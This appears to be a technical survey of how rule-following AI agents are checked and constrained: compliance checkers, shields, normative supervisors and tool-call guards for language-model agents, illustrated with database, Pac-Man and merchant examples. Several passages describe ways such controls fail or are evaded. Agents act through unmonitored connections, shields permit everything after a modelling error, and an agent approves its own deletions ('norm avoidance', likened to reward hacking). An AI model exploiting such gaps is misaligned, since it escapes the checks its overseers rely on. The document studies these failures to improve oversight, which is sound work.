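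A trace is fully compliant if the agent violates no obligation in it. It is weakly compliant if every obligation the agent violates has a secondary duty that the agent fulfils. Three short traces show the difference:

| Trace | Events | Checker's findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:00: agent deletes 200 records with approval | no violations; rules 2 and 3 never triggered | fully compliant |
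| B | 14:00: agent deletes 200 records without approval; 14:40: agent restores them | rule 1 violated and compensated; rule 2 fulfilled; rule 3 never triggered | weakly compliant |
| D | 14:00: agent deletes 200 records without approval; no further action by 15:10 | rules 1, 2 and 3 violated; nothing compensated | non-compliant |

Traces B and D are identical until 14:40, so a checker that runs at 14:20 reports for both that rule 1 has been violated and rule 2 is pending.

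If the log stops at 14:20, the verdict on rule 2 depends on how the checker treats deadlines that haven't yet passed. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, assume that every deadline falls due when the log ends, so the agent would have violated rule 2 even though it had 40 minutes left. That assumption is reasonable for a finished business process but not for a log that was cut off arbitrarily. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) has a separate status, "forced", for an obligation that is still active when the log ends.

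Trace C, in which the agent doesn't restore the records but notifies the owner on time, is a borderline case. Governatori counts a violation as compensated if the agent fulfils each compensating obligation or compensates for violating it. Notifying the owner compensates for the failure to restore, so that failure doesn't prevent the deletion from being compensated, and trace C is weakly compliant. Governatori also mentions a stricter version, which trace C doesn't satisfy because repairing a failed repair isn't enough.

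Trace C also fails the definition in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022), which requires, for each violated obligation, a fulfilled duty that applies exactly when the agent violates that obligation. For the deletion, the only such duty is to restore the records. But if there were several such duties, fulfilling one would be enough. If the company added a rule that the agent must log any unapproved deletion, an agent that logged the deletion and notified the owner would be weakly compliant even though the records were still missing. A company that cares about its records should probably use Governatori's stricter version.

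### Always, eventually, next and until

Many tools for verifying software use linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to propositional logic. Its formulas are true or false at a given step of a trace. A formula is true of the whole trace if it is true at the first step. Let d stand for "the agent deletes records without approval", r for "it restores them", o for "it notifies the owner" and h for "the hour is up":

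| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gp, "always p" | p is true then and at every later step | G¬d: the agent never deletes records without approval |
| Fp, "eventually p" | p is true then or at some later step | Fr: the agent restores the records at some point |
| Xp, "next p" | p is true at the next step | Xo: the agent notifies the owner in the next step |
| p U q, "p until q" | q is true then or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that | ¬h U r: the agent restores the records, and the hour isn't up before it does |

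The logic represents the order of steps but not the time between them, so the deadline needs its own symbol, h. We can then write obedience to rule 2 as G(d → (¬h U r)). Some extensions of the logic attach time limits directly to the operators.

This logic is attractive because it supports model checking, a family of methods for verifying that every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. Edmund Clarke, E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis won the Turing Award for developing it. If temporal formulas could state norms, engineers could use these methods to check whether agents comply with them.

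In an early comparison, *On the Formal Specification of Regulatory Compliance* (2011), Elgammal, Turetken and colleagues tried to write seven requirements for bank loans in two temporal logics and in a language with reparation chains. One requirement was a chain. A supervisor must check the creditworthiness of anyone who asks for more than a million euros, the lack of a check must lead to a "suspense file", and if that fails too, the system must notify the manager. Elgammal and colleagues found no way to express this in temporal logic. The nearest substitute was "or", which ignores the order of the options. But the chain language couldn't express three of the other requirements, such as a manager's risk check before final approval, and they judged temporal logic better overall.

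### The privacy act dispute

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, a paper for a 2015 conference on AI and law, argued that linear temporal logic might not be suitable for norms at all. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for collecting it.
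3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organization with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it compensates for collecting it, but doesn't mean that the collection was ever permitted. The organization therefore wasn't permitted to collect the medical information either, and nothing compensates for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

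Governatori then translated "obligatory" as "always" and "permitted" as "eventually", because the two pairs are related in the same way. In deontic logic, something is permitted exactly when its opposite isn't obligatory. Likewise, p is eventually true exactly when not-p isn't always true.

The translation has a problem when someone breaks a rule. If a stands for "the organization collects personal information", the ban becomes G¬a, and a violation would be G¬a ∧ a, which is a contradiction. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, allows O¬a and a to be true together. To avoid the contradiction, Governatori gave ⊗ a temporal definition, under which ¬a ⊗ b is true if a never happens, or if a happens and b happens at the same step or later.

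With b for "it destroys the personal information unread", c for "there is a court order" and m for "it collects medical information", the act becomes four formulas. All of them are true of the organization's behaviour:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
| ¬c → (¬a ⊗ b) | without a court order, don't collect personal information, or else destroy it | the organization destroys it |
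| c → Fa | with a court order, collecting personal information is permitted | there is no court order |
| G¬a → G¬m | if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G¬a is false, because the organization does collect personal information |
| Fa → Fm | if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | the organization collects both |

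So the formulas classify the organization as compliant, contrary to what the lawyers thought. Governatori's explanation is that a situation with a compensated violation is still legal, so if "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", the violation is itself permitted. He notes that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that it affects any logic that defines permission this way. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) makes a similar case against using temporal logic to check business processes.

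Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example only discredits the translation. "You may collect this" and "you will eventually collect this" have completely different meanings, so it isn't surprising that exchanging one for the other gives wrong results. They instead wrote formulas that describe the behaviour the act allows. With one small simplification, these are:

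| Kind of trace | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(c ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬m)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬c ∧ a) ∧ G((¬c ∧ a) → Fb) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m) |
| Violating | F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (a ∧ ¬Fb))) |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three. The organization's behaviour satisfies the last, because it collects medical information without a court order. Alechina and colleagues add that the compensation would be better expressed with "until", as in "not read until destroyed", and that a real law would set a time limit.

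Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that only one formalization fails, and that someone could sort the traces by hand and then write formulas to match. But he calls that approach useless, because humans would already have done the legal reasoning and because a system will always pass a test derived from its own behaviour.

The complaint about passing is wrong about Alechina and colleagues. They derived their formulas from the act, not from the organization's behaviour, and the organization fails. The complaint about human reasoning is stronger. To write the formulas, they had to work out that "permitted to collect personal information" amounts to "has a court order". If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to repeat that reasoning and rewrite all three formulas. In defeasible deontic logic, they would only have to add a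 rule permitting collection with consent and give it priority over the ban.

### No temporal formula is an obligation

Neufeld and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by asking separately whether a temporal formula can behave as an obligation and whether a formula can describe the traces that comply with one.

They prove that the answer to the first is no. Suppose there were a formula, call it Ob, that meant "p is obligatory given q" and was true of exactly the traces that comply with that obligation. Assume also that at least one trace complies with it. Then:

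1. The trace complies with the obligation, so Ob is true of it.
2. ¬Ob means "p is not obligatory given q", which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so the trace complies with ¬Ob too.
4. So ¬Ob is also true of the trace, which is a contradiction.

The proof works for any logic in which each formula is either true or false of a trace and "not" swaps true and false, so adding more operators about time wouldn't help. In the database agent example, Rule 1 is in force in both traces A and D, but the agent obeys it only in A. A formula that is true of one trace and false of the other therefore can't mean that the rule is in force.

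Describing compliant traces is easier. For the obligation of p given q, the formula is G(q → p), which is true of every trace that never violates the obligation. It looks like the translation that Governatori criticized, but here it doesn't mean that p is obligatory.

Neufeld and colleagues also automate the reasoning that Governatori thought humans would have to do. Their algorithm takes rules in defeasible deontic logic and a list of labels that describe the agent's situation, such as "at a red light". For every combination of labels, a theorem prover derives what is obligatory. If a combination leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the algorithm marks it as bad, and the final formula requires the agent to always avoid bad combinations. The prover already handles exceptions and priorities between rules. With 20 labels there are over a million combinations to check, but the algorithm has to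 run only once, before training. It also handles secondary duties poorly.

### What a checker's report adds

For the database agent, the formula for full compliance with rule 1 is G¬d. It is true of trace A and false of B, C and D. Once the agent has deleted a record without approval, the formula stays false whatever the agent does next, whether it restores the record or wipes the backups. At 14:20 a checker can report that the agent violated rule 1 at 14:00 and has to restore 200 records by 15:00. Regorous can produce such a report after every event, while the agent is still running.

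More formulas can recover some of this information. The three formulas for the privacy act distinguish compensated violations from uncompensated ones, and a company could write a similar set for each of its rules. The company would still have to evaluate the formulas at every step and record the results, which is what a checker does. *Principles and Semantics* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Rotolo, 2021) builds this record into the theory by treating violations and obligations in force as events in time.

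Repeated breaches need still more detail. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes the customer table at 14:00 and the orders table at 14:20, then restores only the orders table at 14:40. The formula G(d → Fr) is true because a restoration follows each deletion, although the customer table is still missing. A checker can give the same wrong result. In the framework of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, triggering an obligation that is already active has no effect, so the two deletions create one duty to restore, and one restoration fulfils it.

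In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. Their example is a ban on littering in a plaza. Picking up the litter repairs the violation, and a separate norm imposes a fine if the person doesn't pick it up in time. If the record had only a single flag for "in violation", nobody could tell which piece of litter a fine was for.

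Another solution is to put variables in the rules. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, use a system in which each observed event creates expectations about later ones. A rule could require that if the agent deletes table V at time T, it restores V within an hour of T. Chesani and colleagues prove that any formula of linear temporal logic can be translated into this system so that the same traces comply. However, a check on the translated formula may never finish.

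All of these methods depend on a complete record. As Alechina, Dastani and Logan note in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a traffic system can fine speeding drivers only if it can observe their speed. If the database agent deletes records through a connection that the company doesn't log, the checker will report no violation.

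## Why an action veto has no state for a broken rule

A compliance checker only reports violations, while an action veto prevents them by blocking forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. The most fully developed kind of veto is the shield, which software computes from a formal safety specification. A shield can guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule if its model of the agent's surroundings is right. But if the agent breaks the rule anyway, the shield has no way to favour repair over further damage.

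### How a shield is built

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a safety specification. Every violation of such a specification happens at a definite point, after which no continuation of the trace can satisfy it. "The agent never deletes records without approval" is a safety specification, because one unapproved deletion violates it permanently. "The agent eventually restores the records" is not, because at any point the agent might still restore them.

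The construction has four steps:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. Rule 1 for the database agent needs only two states, "clean" and "broken". An unapproved deletion moves the automaton from clean to broken, and nothing moves it back.
2. Combine the automaton with a rough model of the environment. This gives a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the events that the model allows.
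3. Compute the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, permit exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the third step works backwards. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state where, whichever action the agent picks, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this until no more states qualify. The states not marked dangerous are the winning region.

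Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the result with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is within the limits, but three seconds of inflow could add six more, and the agent couldn't close the valve in time.

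A shield for the database agent would look ahead in the same way. Suppose the agent can schedule a clean-up job that deletes records at midnight and can't be cancelled. If the owner could withdraw approval before midnight, the shield must stop the agent from scheduling the job, even if the deletion is still hours away.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one, so it also works on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

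### After the specification is broken

Suppose the database agent deletes the customer table at 14:00 without approval. At 14:01 it could restore the table from a backup, delete the orders table, or wipe the backups. The automaton for rule 1 is in its broken state, and all three actions leave it there. A shield permits an action only if the agent can still satisfy the specification afterward, so it blocks all three. A post-shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, has no safe action to substitute.

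This follows from the definition of a safety specification, so it applies to every rule that a shield of this kind can enforce. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a shield's strategy as one that always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, as long as the agent has taken only permitted actions so far. After a violation, the definition no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness proof likewise covers only runs that stay in the winning region.

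A shielded agent can still end up in breach. The company may switch the shield on after the deletion, or the agent may delete records through a connection that the shield doesn't control. Some shields also accept some risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes probabilistic shields, which permit an action if the agent can then keep its risk of a violation over a set number of steps below a threshold. In one demonstration, a delivery drone flew between buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The agents whose shields tolerated a 3% or 5% risk of a crash learned faster and earned more reward than the agent whose shield tolerated none. Those gains are a good reason to use probabilistic shields, but agents that use them will sometimes break a rule.

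A breach can also happen because the model of the environment is wrong, and the shield may then permit everything. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent automatically wins if the environment does something the model rules out, because the guarantee doesn't cover such environments. After that, no action can make the agent lose. Suppose the model assumes that the approval system never reports an approval that doesn't exist. The system then reports one, the agent deletes the customer table, and the shield observes that there was no approval. From then on, the agent may delete the orders table and wipe the backups too.

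An engineer could reset the automaton to "clean" after each breach. This is better than permitting nothing or everything, because rule 1 still protects the orders table. But the shield would treat the agent as if it had never deleted anything. It would permit both restoring the customer table and wiping the backups, since neither is an unapproved deletion of customer records.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback for states outside the winning region. This could be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or a rule that allows only the safest action available. The rule is useful while a violation is likely but hasn't happened yet, because some actions still carry less risk than others. After a violation, it no longer helps the agent choose, because the chance of having violated the specification is 100% whatever the agent does, and every action counts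 as equally safe. A fixed fallback such as "restore from backup" would work, but the designer would be writing a secondary duty by hand, outside the specification.

Some early papers on shields describe a "recovery" phase, but it prevents a violation rather than dealing with one that has already happened. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015) and *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), the shield corrects the output of another program, and during recovery it may depart from what that program proposes. Recovery begins when the program leaves the winning region, before the damage appears. According to both papers, if the shield waited for an unsafe state, it would be too late to correct the outputs.

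These limitations matter for rules that an agent can break and still keep working afterward, which include most of the rules in a company handbook. They are not a serious fault in the settings for which engineers first built shields. For example, once a drone has hit a building, it hardly matters which action the shield would permit next.

### Why rewriting the specification does not help

Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2022 that adding the secondary duty to the specification, which so far covers only rule 1, achieves very little. They considered two kinds of specification, one true of exactly the fully compliant traces and one true of exactly the weakly compliant traces, in which a fulfilled secondary duty makes up for each violation. Their results for both kinds assume that no other norm conflicts with the two duties.

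Their first proposition is that under full compliance, the secondary duty doesn't change which traces pass. A trace that complies with both duties complies with the primary duty. Conversely, the secondary duty applies only once the agent has violated the primary one, so a trace that complies with the primary duty can't violate the secondary duty.

The second proposition is that under weak compliance, the primary duty usually doesn't change which traces comply. Removing a duty can't make a weakly compliant trace non-compliant, as long as no other duty depends on it. Conversely, suppose a trace weakly complies with the remaining duties after we remove the primary duty. The trace must then fulfil the secondary duty whenever it applies. If we restore the primary duty and the agent violates it somewhere in the trace, the secondary duty applies there and the agent fulfils it, which is all that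 weak compliance requires.

The table shows both results for rules 1 and 2 of the database agent:

| Specification | No unapproved deletion | Deletes, restores in time | Deletes, doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance with rules 1 and 2 | passes | fails | fails |
| Full compliance with rule 1 alone | passes | fails | fails |
| Weak compliance with rules 1 and 2 | passes | passes | fails |
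| Weak compliance with rule 2 alone | passes | passes | fails |

We want to rank the three columns from left to right, but a specification can only pass or fail a trace. It can separate clean conduct from the rest, or unrepaired breaches from the rest, but not both.

The word "usually" in the second proposition covers two exceptions. In the first, another norm applies only because the primary duty is in force. For example, a company might require the agent to tell users about any deletion ban it is under. If we remove the ban, this duty disappears too.

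In the second exception, the secondary duty has a secondary duty of its own, as rule 2 has rule 3 in the full set of database rules. Trace C, in which the agent only notifies the owner, fails Neufeld and colleagues' definition of weak compliance. If we remove rule 1, the trace passes, because the only violation left is of rule 2 and the agent fulfils rule 3. So rule 1 changes the result for trace C, but it doesn't make the distinction we want, because an agent that deletes records and restores them in time still passes, just like an agent that never deletes any.

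Neufeld and colleagues think weak compliance is acceptable for legal rules that demand only compensation, such as those in Governatori's privacy act. It isn't acceptable for gentle murder, where it would permit any number of killings as long as they were gentle. The database rules fall in between. A company might not mind a deletion that the agent reverses within minutes, but it wouldn't have written rule 1 if it were indifferent to such deletions.

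### The merchant who stays at home

Neufeld and colleagues tested both kinds of specification on a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, collecting wood and ore on the way, and earns rewards for gathering goods and for delivering them. Bandits attack in two dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in this version. The merchant can't return directly to the cell it just left.

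The merchant has two pacifist norms. It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate, which in this game means handing over its goods. The only way out of its home area goes through a dangerous area, so it can't avoid breaking the first norm there. Later it can choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a second dangerous area.

The specification for full compliance reduces to "never be in danger", so the merchant can't leave home at all. The specification for weak compliance omits the ban on dangerous areas, as the second proposition allows. It requires the merchant to be carrying goods whenever it is in danger, and to have none one step later. The best path then goes through both dangerous areas, because nothing in the specification counts against entering them.

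The researchers also ran the game with a "normative supervisor", a program that checks the agent's options against the norms at every step and chooses a "lesser evil" when no option complies. As they wanted, the merchant went through the danger it couldn't avoid, handed over its goods there, and then took the safe route.

The shielding software was still under development, so the researchers picked out the best compliant paths by hand rather than running the two specifications as shields. This makes the comparison inexact, but on a small map with no randomness it is unlikely to have changed the result, because "never be in danger" rules out leaving home however it is enforced.

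### Adding a "violated" flag

The best defense of shields is that they can allow for recovery after a broken rule. A designer can add a flag to the state that records an unapproved deletion, start a timer, and require a restoration before the timer runs out. The flagged state then counts as safe, and only a missed deadline is unsafe. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats an empty medicine cabinet this way. The agent ought to keep the cabinet full, but an empty cabinet is an ordinary state in which the agent ought to place an order next.

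This is technically sound. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts any requirement with a fixed time limit as a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite point of failure. A shield can also take the past into account if the state includes it. Cano and colleagues store a car's recent positions in the state to enforce rules about speed and acceleration, which depend on several successive positions. They show that a rule about the last k + 1 positions needs only k stored ones, since the shield checks each possible next position before the car moves. A flag and a timer also record the past, but more compactly than a list of positions.

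This shield is also useful because it distinguishes repair from further damage, which a shield for rule 1 alone could not do. Suppose a restoration takes up to ten minutes and needs an intact backup. After the deletion at 14:00, the shield blocks any attempt to wipe the backups, because that would make the deadline impossible to meet. The agent may do other work for a while, but if it hasn't started the restoration by 14:50, the shield blocks every action except the restoration.

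But the flagged shield no longer enforces rule 1. At 13:59, it permits deleting the customer table, provided that the table has a backup and there is time to restore it, because the resulting flagged state counts as safe. If the designer reinstates the ban by marking flagged states as unsafe, the shield prevents the deletion but again gives no guidance if one occurs. Each choice reproduces one of the two propositions.

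The flag can also hide further breaches. Once it is set, deleting the orders table doesn't change it, so the designer needs a separate flag and timer for every table, or perhaps every record.

A cleverer designer could treat the agent's choices differently from other events. The shield would block every unapproved deletion that the agent proposes. If records disappear anyway, because of a faulty approval system or an unmonitored connection, the designer would model the loss as an event in the environment, and the shield would require a restoration. This design works by turning the secondary duty into an ordinary conditional one, and it would be enough for many companies. "If records are missing, restore them" applies whether or not anyone did wrong, as does the duty to return a borrowed car.

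This solution fails when the agent can't do its job without some breach, as in the merchant's case. If the shield blocks every step into danger, the merchant stays at home. The designer could add an exception for the only road out, but would then have to decide in advance which breaches are worth committing, and do so again for every new map.

Another option is to use two shields in order. The first enforces full compliance while that is possible, and the second takes over after a breach and enforces repair. Neufeld and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, an agent that pursues full compliance when it can and falls back on weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely. Using two shields would give the database agent the right priorities, but only through the order of the shields, because neither specification includes that order.

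Always putting the stricter specification first works for full and weak compliance, because every fully compliant trace is also weakly compliant. It doesn't help when neither of two options is stricter. If the agent has time to restore the records or to warn the customers who depend on them, but not both, someone has to decide which matters more. Someone also has to decide whether one large breach is worse than three small ones. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms an agent has violated. Such a scale would settle these cases, but a person has to supply it, because it doesn't follow from which traces pass and which fail.

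### Shields for language-model agents

Developers now put vetoes on language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a booking system or a database. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that blocking alone causes trouble for these agents even when they have broken no rule. The most common failure it found in other guards was stalling, in which the guard blocks a call without giving an alternative, and the agent repeats the call or tries other forbidden ones until it reaches its limit.

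In one test, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight. The company's manual forbids this without an urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. The guard AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another test, a guard that uses a language model as its judge wrongly required the user's confirmation before any action. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, while the agent cycled through the same three calls. An agent would presumably get stuck in a similar way if its shield permitted nothing after a breach.

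MENTOR adds guidance to the veto. A language model translates the company's manual into formulas of linear temporal logic and into limits on the details of each call, such as the class of a ticket. Software then turns the formulas into a game like the ones behind ordinary shields. At each point in the game, it marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to finishing what it has to do. When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted alternative, such as the same booking in economy.

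MENTOR also keeps a list of "open duties", things the agent must do before it ends the task. If a user asks for a flight, the booking is an open duty from the start, and MENTOR blocks the agent from finishing until the booking succeeds or the agent has made a set number of calls.

The guidance helped every agent that Anand and colleagues tested. They counted a task toward an agent's score only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% on a set of airline tasks, and raised the score of Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks. The smallest gain for a commercial model was Claude Haiku 4.5's, from 23% to 26% on retail tasks.

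Still, MENTOR's open duties aren't secondary duties, because they arise from the task and the agent can fulfil all of them without ever breaking a rule. In the underlying game, a call that breaks a rule leads to a dead end, where nothing the agent does next can make the run compliant. MENTOR normally blocks such calls, but it relies on a second language model to interpret the text that tools return. The manual in the example forbids flights of under 500 kilometres. If the second model misread a distance and the agent booked a forbidden flight, nothing in MENTOR would prompt it to suggest cancelling the booking. The company could add a rule about cancelling forbidden flights, but it would face the same choice as the designer with the flag.

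*HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "obligation" for something that follows a blocked action. Its system deals with actions that go out of date while they wait. For example, an agent controlling a drone might send an operator notice, a sensor report, a flight command and a status message that depends on the command. If the map changes before the drone receives the command, HALO blocks the command and the status message but lets the notice and the report through.

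If a blocked command can be corrected, HALO creates a "localized obligation", a record of why it blocked the command, what information needs updating and what may replace it. Park and colleagues write that the record "performs no repair and grants no dispatch authority". The old command never becomes valid again. The agent or another program has to propose a new one, which needs fresh authorization and must pass every check from the beginning. In ten trials with a small physical drone, HALO blocked all ten outdated commands and accepted all ten replacements.

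For the database agent, a blocked deletion would produce such a record, which would require a new approval before the agent could try again. That is sensible, but the database is still intact, so the agent has nothing to repair. If an unapproved deletion got past the checks, HALO would create no obligation to restore anything, because it creates obligations only for actions it has blocked.

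## Supervisors that rank actions by how much they violate

A shield can only permit or block an action. The normative supervisor that guided the merchant in the previous section can also compare forbidden actions, so it can still recommend one when every option breaks a rule. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) explains how the supervisor works and tests it on the arcade game Pac-Man.

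The supervisor works alongside an agent that has already finished training. At each step of the game:

1. It translates the agent's situation into facts, and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that don't comply, and the agent takes whichever remaining action its policy rates highest.
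4. If no action complies, the supervisor scores them all and passes on the best.

To score an action, the supervisor assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. The score is the number of rules that then apply minus the number that the assumption defeats. A principle discussed by the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila inspired this method. When commands in the Vedas conflict, the principle favours the one that conflicts with the fewest others.

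Suppose the database agent has deleted the customer table without approval, and a simplified rule 2 requires it to restore missing records immediately. A shield for rule 1 treated restoring the table and deleting the orders table alike, but the supervisor recommends restoring. If restoring is impossible because the backup server is down, waiting violates one rule and deleting the orders table violates two, so the supervisor ranks waiting higher.

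### The Pac-Man tests

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A special pellet briefly lets it eat ghosts for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues imposed a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. Their agent learned the game over 250 rounds without the rule, then played 1,000 test games in a maze with two ghosts that moved at random.

| Set-up | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
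|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Supervisor with the vegan rule | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

The agent's score fell mostly because it ate fewer ghosts. According to the supervisor's logs, nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was stuck in a corridor between two edible ghosts, where even standing still could result in eating one.

To test a secondary duty, Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They reran the supervisor on one such position from the logs. Moving east or west now violated two rules and standing still violated one, so the supervisor recommended only standing still. This is the right answer, but it comes from a single position, not a batch of games.

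In another test, the first breach cancelled the ban, so after eating one ghost Pac-Man could eat the rest. Over 1,000 games it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned to enter situations where it would get trapped because it earned points from the later ghosts. The evidence is thin, since 55 breaches isn't far from the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain ban. But the incentive they describe is a good reason not to let a duty lapse entirely after one breach.

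### One step at a time

The supervisor doesn't plan ahead, and the agent's policy doesn't account for the norms. Neufeld and colleagues tried a "cautious" rule that kept Pac-Man off the four cells with special pellets, which it doesn't need to win. Pac-Man won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that the policy kept recommending a forbidden cell, and the next best action was sometimes to stay put, which Pac-Man did until a ghost caught it.

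This weakness can also cause breaches. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns into a one-way street leading to a private road. There, it can only trespass or reverse illegally. The supervisor can pick the lesser violation, but a car that had planned a route that followed the rules would have avoided both.

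Calling the prover at every step also takes time. In the vegan tests, a call took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and comparing violations took 45.6 milliseconds. That is fast enough for Pac-Man but could be too slow for an agent with a large rule book or very little time to react.

### Equal punishment for repair and further damage

The obvious remedy is to train the agent on the supervisor's verdicts, so that it learns which situations lead to violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* does this with a penalty of −1 for every action that doesn't comply. The agent learns to predict its future penalties and its future game rewards separately. In one version, it keeps only the actions with the smallest predicted penalty, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

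The paper tested this in a tiny maze with one ghost:

| Set-up | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 0 |
| Training with penalties | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Training with penalties, with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Planning and supervision work better together. In a larger maze, where the agent could only roughly estimate its penalties, the version that always put avoiding penalties first never left its starting point.

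The penalty fails for secondary duties. Suppose the agent has a duty to do a, and a duty to do b if it doesn't do a. Since a is currently impossible, the agent must choose between b and some other action, c. Because a is obligatory and the agent can take only one action at a time, the prover derives that b and c are both forbidden. Each gets −1, so the agent has no reason to choose b over c. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would apply to both.

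Neufeld confirmed this by training the merchant with penalties. The merchant took the right route, entering only the dangerous area it couldn't avoid. But once there it fought the bandits, because fighting let it keep its goods and carried the same penalty as handing them over.

### Counting violations

Neufeld's solution is to count. The program adds the chosen action to the facts, derives every obligation in force, and counts those that it can't show to be fulfilled:

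| Action | Duty to do a | Duty to do b if not a | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | fulfilled | not triggered | 0 | 0 |
| b | violated | fulfilled | 1 | −1 |
| c | violated | violated | 2 | −1 |

The penalties are the same as before, but the agent now breaks ties by the number of immediate violations. It finds the actions with the smallest predicted penalty, keeps those with the fewest immediate violations, and picks the most rewarding of these. With this tie-break, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

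On another map, avoiding the second dangerous area meant passing through two more later. The merchant deliberately entered the second area and handed over its goods there too. That seems sensible for a rule about dangerous places, but it would be much more controversial for a rule against killing, since many people think you shouldn't kill once even to avoid having to kill twice later.

Neufeld also reduced the time spent running the prover by computing the counts in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and cut training time by about 99.5%. However, each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so the method may not be practical for a long rule book.

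These tests involve one small game, in which fighting and handing over the goods had equal predicted penalties. An agent with rougher predictions would rarely get exact ties, so the count might seldom matter.

### When a count misleads

Counting violations treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the database agent can restore the customer table in two ways. One goes through a public server and exposes the customers' data, which breaks one rule. The other is secure but skips a log entry and uses the wrong file name, which breaks two. If the predicted penalties are equal, the agent chooses the public server because that breaks fewer rules.

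The result also depends on how the rules are written. Splitting "log every restoration in the standard format" into two rules can make ignoring it count as two violations. But deleting 200 records counts as one violation unless the translation has a separate symbol for each record.

An immediate count of violations also doesn't measure whether repair remains possible. When the backup server is down, wiping the backups and waiting each count as one violation of the duty to restore. Training could teach the agent the difference, because without backups it would keep violating that duty at every later step. But the training penalty counts the steps that contain a violation, not the total number of violations, so one step that breaks five rules gets a smaller penalty than two steps that break one each.

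An agent can also keep its violation count low by gaming the rules. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and treats it as related to reward hacking. For example, an agent that could approve its own deletions would never violate rule 1.

Priorities between rules don't rank violations by seriousness, because in defeasible deontic logic they only settle conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions. "Restore the records" and "warn the customers" don't contradict each other, even when there is time for only one. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work, but warns that penalties of different sizes make it hard to predict what a trained agent will do.

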